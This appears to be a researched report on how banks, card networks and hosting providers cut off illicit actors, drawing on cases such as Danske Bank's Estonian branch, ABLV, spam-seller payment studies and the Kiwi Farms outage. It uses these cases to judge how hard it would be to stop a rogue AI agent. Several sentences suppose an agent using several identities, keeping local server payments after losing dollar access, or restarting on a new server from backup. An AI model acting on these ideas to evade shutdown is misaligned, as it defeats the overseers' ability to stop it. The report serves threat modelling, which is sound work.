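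Nested accounts, which let one bank make payments through another bank's account, weaken the effect of a refusal. Several American banks closed the accounts of ABLV, a large Latvian bank, over concerns about its customers. ABLV kept making dollar payments through other foreign banks, according to *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Many American banks were therefore still handling ABLV's payments indirectly.

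### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007. Sampo owned a bank in Estonia that had served customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries since the 1990s. Danske turned the Estonian bank into a branch the following year and continued to serve these customers.

The best account of these customers is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm that Danske hired to investigate. The branch had only 3,000 to 4,000 such customers at any one time and about 10,000 in total from 2007 to 2015. Those 10,000 moved roughly €200 billion through it, an average of €20 million each. By the end of 2013, the branch held 44% of all foreigners' deposits in Estonian banks.

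When the report came out, investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those with the most signs of risk, and considered almost all of them suspicious. About 3,500 shared an address, phone number or similar detail with many other suspicious customers. About 1,700 others had moved amounts that did not match the revenue in their public accounts. Many were shell companies of the kind that Findley and colleagues found easy to buy. Six British partnerships, for example, made most of the branch's payments that may have been part of the "Azerbaijani Laundromat", a money-laundering scheme reported in the press.

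Bruun & Hjejle expected that a large part of the €200 billion was suspicious but gave no figure, because the investigators had assessed customers and not individual payments. A suspicious payment is also not necessarily criminal. Proving money laundering requires showing that the money came from a crime, and a bank rarely has enough information to do so.

### Who supplied the dollars

Many of these customers wanted to pay in dollars, so the branch needed correspondent accounts at American banks. The branch moved about $160 billion for these customers through three American banks, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted when it pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud.

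Prosecutors did not name the three banks, but press reports make it possible to guess. JPMorgan stopped serving the branch in 2013, while Deutsche Bank and Bank of America continued for another two years, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank, BofA, JPM Drawn into Danske Money Laundering Probe* (2018). JPMorgan's notice that it wanted to end the relationship also appears in Danmarks Domstole's *Kendelse om edition*, a Danish court document about the disclosure of evidence. The dates suggest the following:

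| Prosecutors' name | Probable identity | Stopped serving the branch | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank 1 | JPMorgan | Autumn 2013 | $34 billion for non-resident customers, 2011–13 |
| US Bank 2 | Deutsche Bank's American unit | October 2015 | Over $267 billion for all the branch's customers, 2007–15 |
| US Bank 3 | Bank of America | January 2016, when the business closed | $3.8 billion for non-resident customers, from October 2013 |

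Deutsche Bank's total comes from the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist*, a 2023 settlement with the bank. The total is higher than the prosecutors' $160 billion because the prosecutors counted only the non-resident customers.

As early as 2008, staff from the first correspondent, an American bank, learned on a visit to Estonia that the branch advised customers who had attracted questions to split their business among two or three companies, so that the correspondent's monitoring would not notice them. The correspondent objected. Danske replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and that separate companies made a customer's business more transparent.

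The practice continued, as a case from 2011 illustrates. The first bank asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under American sanctions. A manager at the branch named the company's owner but, when asked, said there was nothing more to know about the company or its affiliates, although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. When the American bank then refused to handle the company's payments, she replied that the company no longer had an account. That was true, but the company had closed the account itself, and its owner continued to do business through the other three.

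The owner of the shell companies was like the agent with several identities in the earlier arithmetic. The correspondent could recognise and refuse one shell company at a time, but the owner lost only that company. The first bank later required written confirmation that a foreign bank had dropped the owner as well as the company.

### A replacement in three months

By the summer of 2013 Danske expected to lose the account and was looking for what its executives called a "plan b". Its chief risk officer suggested that Danske ask to close the account before the American bank did, and then "determine future strategy before the next one drops out!" The American bank accepted a voluntary closure because it wanted to keep its other business with Danske, and on 1 August the two sides agreed to close the account within 90 days.

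Danske had a new account at the third bank by October. It told the bank that it wanted to use fewer payment providers, and did not mention the first bank's concerns. The third bank asked the branch on a form to identify its high-risk customers. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering answered that it had none, although he had helped write a memo about them the year before. He also described an automatic transaction-monitoring system that did not exist. One of the third bank's managers later said that it would have been important to know about the first bank's concerns before opening the account.

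The first bank's departure therefore had little effect on the branch's customers, partly because it left so discreetly. If the third bank had learned why the first had left, Danske would probably have had to find another bank. But the third bank handled less than a tenth of the about $40 billion in non-resident customers' payments that passed through the United States from 2014 to 2016. Most of the rest probably went through the second bank, which had served the branch all along.

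In May 2015 the third bank asked Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies. Danske did nothing for three months. When the second bank left that autumn, Danske also sent its share of the payments to the third bank, without telling the third bank. The redirected payments included more than $200 million from non-resident customers in the last few months before the business closed.

### Why the flow lasted so long

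Danske and the Danish supervisor also received warnings. In 2007 Russia's central bank told Danske that suspicious transactions at the Estonian bank came to billions of roubles a month. Estonia's financial supervisor criticised the bank's checks the same year. It informed the Danish supervisor of its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, published by Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank.

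The supervisor and the bank's head office tended to refer these warnings back to the people they were about. The Danish supervisor, the Danish FSA, says it responded to an early inquiry by asking Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who both said there was no problem. In 2012 Danske's head office asked the branch to explain itself, then passed much of its answer on to the supervisor without checking it.

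Head office could not look for itself because the branch used a different computer system from the rest of the bank. Danske had planned to move the branch to the shared system but cancelled the project in 2008 because of the expense. Many of the customer files were also in Estonian or Russian. Danske did not audit the branch properly until a whistleblower came forward in December 2013. The auditors then confirmed within a few days that some customers were shell companies with false or missing information in their files.

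Danske still took two more years to close the business, which had earned over half of the branch's profits. One executive recalled the chief executive urging caution because there was "a lot of money" in it. About a quarter of the $160 billion went through American banks after the whistleblower's first report.

Danske's lies explain only part of the correspondents' leniency. The Federal Reserve found that Deutsche Bank had consistently rated the branch as high-risk and filed many reports of suspicious activity by the branch's customers. Senior compliance staff also raised serious concerns in 2013 and 2014. Deutsche Bank could have concluded that the account was dangerous without knowing that the branch's answers were false, but it kept the account until October 2015. The Federal Reserve fined it $46.2 million over the relationship. Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the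 Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty*.

Something similar had already happened with FBME, a bank registered in Tanzania and based in Cyprus. Berthelsen (2020) reports in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* that JPMorgan grew frustrated with FBME's explanations of its transactions and left in 2009. Deutsche Bank stayed until 2014, leaving after the US Treasury had publicly named FBME as a money-laundering concern. FBME disputed the accusation.

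### HSBC and its Mexican bank

A correspondent can be just as careless when the weak bank belongs to the same company. HSBC's American bank held accounts for HSBC Mexico. In a 2012 settlement with the Justice Department, HSBC admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. Traffickers sometimes deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash at HSBC Mexico in a single day, using boxes made to fit the tellers' windows.

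HSBC's American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category, so it did not properly monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico in the late 2000s. Senior executives at the parent company knew that the Mexican bank's controls were poor but did not tell their American colleagues. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in forfeiture and penalties.

The $881 million was well under 1% of the unmonitored transfers. Closing HSBC Mexico's accounts would have stopped the traffickers from using that route, but it would also have cut off much more lawful business. The choice was easier in Estonia, where most of the non-resident customers investigators examined looked suspicious.

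### Cutting off the weak bank

The United States can forbid American banks to deal with a foreign bank that it has no power to close, such as one in Latvia or Cyprus. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank to be "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury must have reasonable grounds and consult the secretary of state and the attorney general, but it doesn't need a criminal conviction.

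The US Treasury can then impose any of five "special measures". The first four make American banks keep records or report information on the foreign bank's business. The fifth restricts or prohibits correspondent accounts, so a bank under a full prohibition can no longer make dollar payments through the United States.

In February 2018, FinCEN proposed a full prohibition against ABLV, Latvia's second-largest bank, with assets of about $4.6 billion. ABLV itself rated 90% of its customers high-risk. FinCEN accused its managers of making money laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices", bribing Latvian officials, and handling payments for parties connected to North Korea's missile programme.

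ABLV no longer had any American accounts of its own, so the proposal also had to cover nested access through other foreign banks' accounts. American banks would have to screen payments for ABLV's name and warn any foreign bank they believed to be serving ABLV not to pass on ABLV's payments. A foreign bank that passed them on anyway could lose its own account in New York, a threat that works much like secondary sanctions.

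This was only a proposal, open for public comment until April. But *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that other banks often close the named bank's accounts as soon as FinCEN announces a finding. Before any rule was final, ABLV's depositors withdrew €600 million in deposits and securities, equal to 18% of the bank's liabilities the previous September, according to figures from Latvia's regulator in The National, an Emirati newspaper. The regulator then suspended the bank's payments.

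ABLV's chief executive said that the bank still met capital and liquidity rules. But *ECB pulls the plug on Latvia's failing ABLV Bank* (Koranyi and Gelzis, 2018) reports that its managers could not raise enough cash, even with offers of emergency help from the central bank. On 23 February, ten days after FinCEN's announcement, the ECB (2018), the euro area's central bank, determined that ABLV was failing or likely to fail.

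FinCEN had expected that ABLV could continue lawful business in other currencies, since it had correspondent accounts in euros, yen, pounds and others. Instead the bank went into liquidation, and FinCEN eventually withdrew the proposed prohibition as unnecessary.

ABLV was unusually fragile because its customers were mostly foreign companies with little reason to stay once they could no longer count on moving their money. A bank with local depositors or government backing might last much longer, as China's Bank of Kunlun did after losing access to the American financial system.

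It is less clear where ABLV's customers went. Some got their money out before the regulator suspended payments, and the owner of a shell company can open an account in another country. When FinCEN withdrew its proposal, it noted that Latvia had strengthened its laws and that deposits from non-residents had fallen substantially. Latvia's industry of serving shell companies had shrunk, so a customer who wanted a similar bank probably had to look outside the country.

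JPMorgan's private refusal to remain a correspondent for Danske's Estonian branch set the branch back by a few months of work, but a public finding by the US government destroyed ABLV in under two weeks. A regulator with this power can tolerate some weak banks if it finds them and cuts them off faster than their customers can move to others. Cutting a bank off can be very quick, but finding it may be slow. More than eight years passed between the first warnings about Danske's Estonian business and its closure.

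Cutting off a bank's foreign correspondent accounts can't stop every payment. The bank may not need a foreign correspondent to handle domestic payments in the local currency. An AI agent could therefore keep paying for local servers through the bank after it lost its dollar account, provided the bank survived.

### Newer orders against Mexican firms

In June 2025 FinCEN used a newer law, aimed at the trade in fentanyl and other opioids, against the Mexican banks CIBanco and Intercam and the Mexican brokerage Vector. It accused them of laundering money for drug cartels, which they denied, and ordered American financial institutions to stop sending money to them or receiving it from them. These orders were final from the start, unlike the ABLV proposal.

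Mexico's banking regulator took over management of the firms within days. FinCEN postponed the ban twice, from July to October, which gave Mexico time to move some of the firms' business elsewhere. Another Mexican bank, Kapital, agreed to buy Intercam, while CIBanco lost its licence shortly before the ban took effect. Like ABLV, the firms did not survive in their old form, but the delay made it easier for lawful customers to keep their services.

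FinCEN has since tried to use Section 311 more narrowly. The law firm Cooley's *FinCEN’s NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* reports that FinCEN proposed restrictions on a class of transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments that it believed had helped a drug-trafficking organisation. Such restrictions apply to suspicious customers' transactions, so a bank that serves one of those customers need not lose its other payments. But American banks then have to recognise the transactions, which is harder than blocking a bank by name.

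### Lawful customers who lose their banks

Correspondents also withdraw from banks that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. Berthelsen reports that JPMorgan reviewed hundreds of clients and dropped many after an American regulator criticised its controls in early 2013. The bank said that year it would spend $4 billion on improving compliance.

Small countries are especially vulnerable to this because checking a bank costs about the same however little business it brings. Suppose a correspondent earns $50,000 a year from a bank on a small island but would have to spend $80,000 a year to check it properly. The correspondent would lose money by keeping the account, even if every customer on the island were honest. A large bank in a riskier country might bring in $5 million a year, which would easily cover much more thorough checks.

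Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of cross-border payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money, so part of the decline was in the places that worried regulators. But banks also withdrew for commercial reasons. A payment that passes through more banks is usually slower and more expensive.

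Some of the harm fell on exporters. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues followed firms in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost correspondent banks because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. These firms exported less, and some stopped exporting altogether. Selling more at home made up for only part of the loss, so their revenue fell and they employed fewer people.

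When correspondent banks withdraw from a risky country, they can do more lasting harm to its ordinary firms than to the customers they wanted to avoid. Exporters and money launderers can both change banks in principle, but an exporter may have borrowed from its local bank for years and have nobody on its staff who knows how to open an account abroad. The owners of Danske's shell companies had spare companies ready and a branch that helped them.

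## How far did pressure through the card networks stop spam sellers?

A card payment also passes through a chain of institutions. An online shop sends the customer's card details to its acquiring bank, which passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. If the issuing bank approves the payment, it later sends the money back along the same route. Thousands of banks can act as acquirers, but only Visa and Mastercard reach most shoppers in Western countries.

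Around 2010, sellers of impotence pills, fake watches and pirated software used the card networks to collect money from people who clicked on links in spam. Many banks refused such customers, but the sellers had the resources to look for one that would accept them. Researchers could trace the firms a seller used by buying something from it.

### Comparing the layers

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which of a spam seller's suppliers would be hardest to replace. They gathered almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, used software to visit the sites, and grouped the shops by who ran them. The drug, replica and software shops used about 69,000 domain names but belonged to only 45 sales programmes. These programmes design the shops, arrange payment and delivery, and pay independent spammers a commission, typically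 30–50% of each sale.

One sale could involve firms in half a dozen countries. A network of hijacked computers sent an advert for Viagra that linked to a shop with a Russian domain name and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan. The pills came from Chennai, India.

The team attempted 120 purchases, and 76 produced payment records that identified the acquiring bank. Only 13 banks appeared in these records. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods, with each programme weighted by the amount of spam advertising it. This figure assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true of the team's purchases with two exceptions.

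The supply of domain names was also concentrated. A single Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had supplied almost 40% of those in the spam. But if it had refused to serve spam sellers, they could have switched to one of about 900 others. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged whether a layer was a bottleneck by the number of alternatives and the cost of switching, including sales lost during the switch.

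| Layer | Alternatives | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosts | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month for a host that resists complaints |
| Registrars | About 900 | Under $1 per domain name in bulk |
| Acquiring banks | Thousands, but few that knowingly accept high-risk sellers | Setup fees, and days or weeks of checks |

Payments were the clear bottleneck, like the card networks in the earlier example of an agent that needs several layers. The team kept placing orders for another four months to see where sellers went when they changed banks. Many programmes kept the same bank. Of the nine the team named as changing banks, six moved to another of the original 13. The other three, all among the largest drug programmes, moved to a single new bank, also in Azerbaijan.

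Nearly all of the world's banks must have stayed out of the trade, even if the purchases missed some lenient ones, yet the few willing banks were enough to sustain a large industry. But because there were so few, someone with power over them could hope to stop them all from serving spam sellers.

### The customer's bank as a gatekeeper

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American issuing banks could refuse certain payments to acquiring banks known to serve spam sellers. A few undercover purchases would keep the list up to date, and issuers could add a bank to it faster than a seller could open an account at a new one. American issuers already blocked some payments to online casinos in this way.

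Partial coverage works much better among the banks that issue customers' cards. A seller needs only one acquiring bank, but every customer's own bank has to approve the payment. If the issuers of 60% of cards refuse, the seller loses roughly 60% of its potential customers, even if all other issuers approve payments. But the team expected serious political obstacles to this plan, and the campaign that followed pressured acquiring banks instead.

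### How a complaint reaches an acquiring bank

An acquiring bank must accept a card network's rules before it can give merchants access to the network. Those rules forbid selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, according to Krebs on Security (2012), a cybercrime news site. A network can therefore object to a sale of pills to an American even if the sale is legal in Azerbaijan, and it doesn't need help from a court there.

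A company whose brand a seller has copied first makes a test purchase. The payment record identifies the seller's bank and account, and the company complains to the card network, which warns the bank. The bank can dispute the complaint. If it doesn't, it must prevent further sales of this kind or face increasing fines. As a last resort, the network can stop the bank from serving merchants at all.

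Visa strengthened these rules in June 2011. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required a bank taking on new high-risk online sellers to have at least $100 million in capital. This excluded small banks that might have had little to lose.

Losing an account also costs the seller money. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller taking $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and might lose it all if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

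### What sellers did after a complaint

Several of the same researchers measured the results in *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). Over two years they completed 429 purchases from 40 sales programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They also obtained details of roughly 170 complaints that brand owners had made through the card networks. With few exceptions, a seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint.

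McCoy and colleagues then looked at what happened the next time someone tried to buy from the same programme. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that sellers had stopped using without any known complaint:

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Software, no complaint | Drugs, after complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 41% | 9% | 13% |
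| Went through a different bank | 47% | 41% | 78% | 50% |
| Did not succeed | 18% | 18% | 13% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 44 | 32 | 16 |

For drugs and software together, 69% of the next purchases after a complaint went through a different bank, 11% went through the same bank and 21% failed. Without a complaint, 36% went through the same bank and 18% failed. Complaints were strongly associated with a change of bank, but the small difference in failures could be due to chance.

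This comparison probably understates what complaints achieved, because it includes only accounts that had already fallen out of use. A seller that nobody complained about might keep an account for a long time; one drug programme kept its account at a Latvian bank for over a year. But brand owners chose which sellers to complain about, and some purchases may have failed because the seller recognised a test buyer.

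Many sellers had prepared for losing an account. Of the 33 that moved to a different bank after a complaint, 13 went to an account the researchers had already seen them use. One drug programme spread its sales over four banks. Spare accounts made each refusal less damaging, although the seller had to pay to open and maintain them.

### Why software sellers did worse than drug sellers

In November 2011 one large software manufacturer began complaining about every programme that sold pirated software, and it pursued each new account they opened. A bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble almost immediately, however much the seller was willing to pay. One programme told its spammers it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software.

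A week later, another post announced that all the software programmes had closed, but at least two survived by dropping the manufacturer's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it, so the manufacturer then had no grounds to act against them. A Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. That may explain some of the disruption, but not why sellers had so much trouble with the banks they tried next.

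There were more drug sellers, they were more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. The sellers adapted by screening out test buyers, replacing brand names with generic ones, disguising what kind of business they ran, and finding new banks. By mid-2012 much of the trade had moved to Mauritius, Georgia and China.

These changes were expensive. When one drug programme began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. The manager of another programme wrote that Visa's fines had reached $25,000 for every domain selling the best-known brands, and that all the large programmes had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars.

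In comments under the Krebs on Security article, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, said that drug programmes kept only 10–20% of their revenue as profit and that the fees on new accounts had roughly doubled. A seller that keeps $15 from $100 of sales after paying $10 for card processing would keep only $5 if the fee doubled. Savage also said that two drug programmes had essentially shut down.

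Sellers also tried PayPal, bank transfers, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, but sales fell by about 90% because American shoppers would not use them. One large drug programme had received 96% of its revenue through credit card networks. Savage expected the alternatives to work better when buyers were desperate, such as people paying a ransom to recover their files or seeking opioids. The networks' power over spam sellers therefore depended on ordinary shoppers' unwillingness to pay any other way, and a business with a few determined customers would have lost much less.

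### Why networks often choose not to act

Card networks could use this power against many more merchants than they do. *Two-Card Monte*, a BuzzFeed News investigation based on court records, company documents and more than 120 interviews, describes why they have little incentive to do so. Visa and Mastercard earn about 0.1% of every sale, including fraudulent ones, while the banks have to refund defrauded customers. No single American regulator is responsible for the networks.

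Visa's head of compliance testified that the company had not expelled a merchant in at least 16 years. One reason he gave was that an online merchant could change its name and come back. The networks relied on fines, which banks usually passed on to the merchant.

About $5 million in fines in one year did not stop iWorks, an American company that prosecutors accused of charging people for things they had not agreed to buy. Banks had entered its founder and his companies 29 times in a Mastercard database of merchants that banks had dropped. But Mastercard treated the database as information for banks, which were free to accept anyone listed in it.

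The networks were even more reluctant to exclude banks. In 2016 Mastercard's head of merchant fraud control testified that he knew of only one case in which the company had even restricted a bank's access. After an audit in 2012, Visa cut off FBME, the Tanzanian-registered bank that JPMorgan had stopped serving in 2009. Mastercard kept FBME, although one of the bank's executives wrote later in 2012 that FBME's disputed payments had reached 14 times the permitted level. There were only two networks in the layer, and the lenient one still gave FBME's merchants access to a large share of the world's shoppers.

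Banks in China were harder to discipline because the card networks wanted their business. Damon McCoy, lead author of *Priceless*, later made more than 300 purchases of fake luxury goods, another of the main products behind spam, according to *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016). Three major Chinese banks handled 97% of those purchases. The banks closed the sellers' accounts after complaints, but the sellers soon reappeared, often with the same web address and at the same bank, according to *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (Michigan Public, 2016).

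Visa's fines ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders, which was little for such large banks. McCoy said that Visa could not press the banks too hard because they did a lot of legitimate business and gave it access to a huge market. Large banks responded most to secondary sanctions because they had the most to lose, but Visa would also have lost a lot by expelling these banks, so the threat of expulsion was unconvincing. Payments for fake luxury goods were about as concentrated as payments to spam sellers had been in 2010, but they were still not easy to stop.

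### WikiLeaks and the danger of a strong chokepoint

The card networks have acted quickly under scrutiny from politicians or the press. Mastercard told Congress in 2004 that it had made banks remove 370 websites selling illegal drugs, after a House committee had begun an inquiry. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard dropped the pornography site Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported on abusive videos there.

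The card networks had also dropped WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents and relied on donations, after it released US State Department documents in 2010. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime at that point. A seller of counterfeit pills was breaking a written rule, and a test purchase could show it. WikiLeaks was a publisher cut off from donations because of what it had published, so the blockade became a standard example of how payment companies can abuse their position.

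Visa and Mastercard's refusal to process donations to WikiLeaks was powerful for the same reason that complaints against spam sellers were. WikiLeaks could have looked for another bank if one had refused it, but no acquiring bank could restore Visa or Mastercard donations while the networks refused them. Strengthening a network's control over banks therefore makes both justified and wrongful refusals harder to escape. WikiLeaks supporters could still give in other ways, and they were probably more willing to take the trouble than someone shopping for cheap software.

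### Criminal card processing since 2012

Pressure on sellers created a market for specialists who obtained card processing for them and replaced accounts that banks had closed. By 2016, many sellers of counterfeit goods were paying for this service, according to *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016). The specialists shared blacklists of suspected test buyers and knew how to set up shell companies and bank accounts.

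McCoy still considered payments the best place to intervene. In *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, a 2018 report from the anti-cybercrime association APWG, he explained that new companies and accounts took much more time and money to set up than a new website.

Brand owners continued to complain through the International Anti-Counterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade association. By 2015 the IACC had helped close over 4,900 payment accounts that served 200,000 websites, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese banks a haven for Web counterfeits* (2015). Each account served about 40 websites on average, so closing one could disrupt far more than taking down a single site. The IACC's *RogueBlock® Initiative* (2023), a brochure for the complaints service, reports thousands of closed accounts and hundreds of thousands of affected websites in total, but not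 how many of the sellers found another bank.

Other fraudulent merchants charged customers for subscriptions or services they had never knowingly agreed to buy. Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* (2017) describes small payment processors that tolerated unusually many disputed payments in return for much higher fees. The fees varied, but Wirecard, a German processor that had already appeared in both spam studies, charged one pornography company 10% in 2017, when ordinary merchants typically paid 2–3%, according to Electronic Payments International.

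Large processors have faced similar accusations. *Dirty Payments* (2025), by the European journalism network EIC, accused the French company Worldline and its German subsidiary of processing billions of euros in dubious payments over a decade. When one division had too many fraudulent customers, Worldline allegedly moved them to another, according to Finextra's *Worldline shares tumble over media allegations of fraud cover up*. If so, customers refused by one part of the company could still take card payments through another.

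Worldline (2025) replied that it had tightened its controls since 2023 and dropped merchants that did not meet them. Two days later, prosecutors in Brussels opened an investigation into Worldline's Belgian unit.

Some gatekeepers may have taken part in fraud. In November 2025 police arrested 18 people over a scheme that allegedly used stolen card details to create 19 million fake subscriptions between 2016 and 2021. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinated the operation, put the losses at at least €300 million. Five of the suspects were executives or compliance staff at four German payment companies, and investigators believe they gave the fraudsters access to card payments for a fee. The fraudsters spread the payments across shell companies, mostly in Britain and Cyprus.

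A card network can spot such a scheme more easily than any one bank because it sees payments from all of them. Visa describes a ring that advertised bargains on social media and then charged buyers for expensive subscriptions. The ring used around 1,000 merchants at 21 European acquiring banks and took in about €85 million before Visa shut it down. That averages only about €85,000 per merchant, so a bank looking at one of its own merchants might have seen little cause for alarm.

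Card networks now seem more willing to look for scam merchants without waiting for a complaint. Capezza (2025) reports in *Protecting Consumer Payments, One Billion Dollars at a Time* that Visa's scam team helped remove more than 25,000 scam merchants in just over a year. This is Visa's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those merchants stayed out of business. According to Payments Dive, Visa detected about another $1 billion in scam payments in the second half of 2025, making scams the largest category of consumer payment fraud.

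Passing a bank's initial checks may also have become easier. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes scam merchants that open accounts with professional-looking websites and business documents, often made with the help of AI. Issuing banks decline an unusually large share of payments to these merchants, but the merchants often stay active because their paperwork looks legitimate.

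## How quickly do banned websites and marketplaces find new hosts?

Levchenko and colleagues found in 2011 that spam sellers could replace a web host far more cheaply than a bank. A website should be harder to restore if its host, the seller of its domain name and the networks that carry its traffic all refuse it within a few weeks. That happened in 2022 to Kiwi Farms, the largest and longest-running online harassment forum, and Vu, Hutchings and Anderson measured the results in *No Easy Way Out* (2023).

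### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Members of Kiwi Farms harass people they dislike and publish private information about them. Their targets have included feminists, trans people and people with disabilities, and some targets have killed themselves.

Businesses had been refusing to serve the forum for years. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal cut it off in 2016, and hundreds of firms that rent out virtual servers banned it between 2014 and 2019. None of this reduced its activity overall. Losing card payments could ruin a spam seller, but a forum can run on very little income. In 2021, a company that had registered the forum's domain name dropped it as a customer, but gave it 14 days to find another registrar.

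In August 2022 a member of the forum falsely told police in London, Ontario that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, which brought armed police to her home. She then campaigned on Twitter for Cloudflare to drop the forum. Cloudflare is an American company that protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with so much traffic that it stops responding. Such an attack can cost as little as $10, so a site with many enemies needs protection to stay online.

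Cloudflare at first said that it would rather act on a court order than on public opinion. But it withdrew on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began, citing an immediate threat to human life. Other firms followed:

| Date in 2022 | Who refused | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Activity fell by about 20%, but the forum stayed up at a Russian address |
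| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare | The Russian address went down |
| 15 September | DiamWall, another protection service, and a domain-name provider | All its addresses were down by 18 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, a major internet carrier | The forum was down for another week |

The forum first came back on 27 September, 24 days after Cloudflare withdrew. It returned from the second outage on 30 October and then stayed up with few interruptions. It took eight weeks to come back reliably, but was completely unreachable for only about two of them.

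Zayo is one of only about 15 carriers at the top level of the internet, far fewer than the number of hosting companies. At least three others, Lumen, Arelion and GTT, also refused to carry the forum's traffic at times. Refusals by more than a quarter of these carriers did not keep the forum offline, because it could route its traffic through other networks.

The forum could recover mainly because its owner had all its posts and could put them on any server. He moved it to a hosting company he had founded and used open-source software to build his own protection against attacks. Users learned where to find the forum from a Telegram channel, where its operators posted 107 announcements. An AI agent with a backup of its files could restart on a new server in the same way, although it might need much more computing power than a forum.

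### What the forum lost

Posts, active users and visits were still down by about half at the end of 2022. About 87% of casual users had left, but about half of the core users, the 9% of members who had written 80% of the posts, stayed. They wrote around three posts a day, compared with 3.5 before.

Little of this loss seems to have come from activity moving elsewhere. Activity moved to Telegram during the outages but declined there once the forum returned, and the main rival forum did not grow significantly. The publicity also attracted newcomers. Visits doubled the day after Cloudflare withdrew, and nearly 1,500 newcomers had posted by the end of the year. Their posts were at first considerably more toxic than those of existing members. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were any safer.

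The people who wanted the forum closed lost interest sooner than those who wanted it open. The campaign's tweets peaked at nearly 900 in a day on 25 August and had almost stopped within a few weeks. The activist tweeted that the forum was dead and that she was moving on to another campaign, but it was back soon afterwards. Between May and July 2023, after further attacks and refusals, it moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

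Harica, a Greek organisation, hesitated to refuse the forum service because its refusal might work. It is one of only two authorities that issue the certificates dark-web sites use to prove their identity. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but it postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. Cloudflare and DiamWall, by contrast, had both said that their own refusals would only delay the forum.

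### Bulletproof hosts

People who expect complaints about their sites can rent a server from a "bulletproof" host, which knowingly accepts abusive customers and helps them stay online.

Even a bulletproof host has upstream providers. Its servers need IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find one another, and they need other networks to carry their traffic. Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks with their own blocks of addresses. Security companies could recognise such a network by the unusual amount of abuse coming from it and then block all of its addresses at once.

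Later hosts avoided this by renting servers from ordinary hosting companies and reselling them. Abusive traffic then came from the same address blocks as traffic from thousands of innocent customers.

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, one of the largest hosts of this kind, and seized more than seven years of business records. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used the records to examine where its servers came from and who paid for them. MaxiDed had no IP addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosts, and it took 20% of each sale. For each server, the merchant chose from a list which abuses to permit, such as sending spam or running an unlicensed pharmacy.

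The servers came from 394 upstream providers, and 15 of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold. Noroozian and colleagues doubted that pressure on those 15 would have achieved much, because hundreds of other providers were available and the two main merchants had only five of the 15 in common. The providers also could not easily have noticed the problem, since most merchants bought servers like ordinary customers and public address records did not show that they were reselling them.

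MaxiDed's merchants advertised 14,931 server packages that allowed abuse, but customers bought only about 20% of them. The host had 6,782 paying customers, about two-thirds of whom bought at least one server that allowed abuse.

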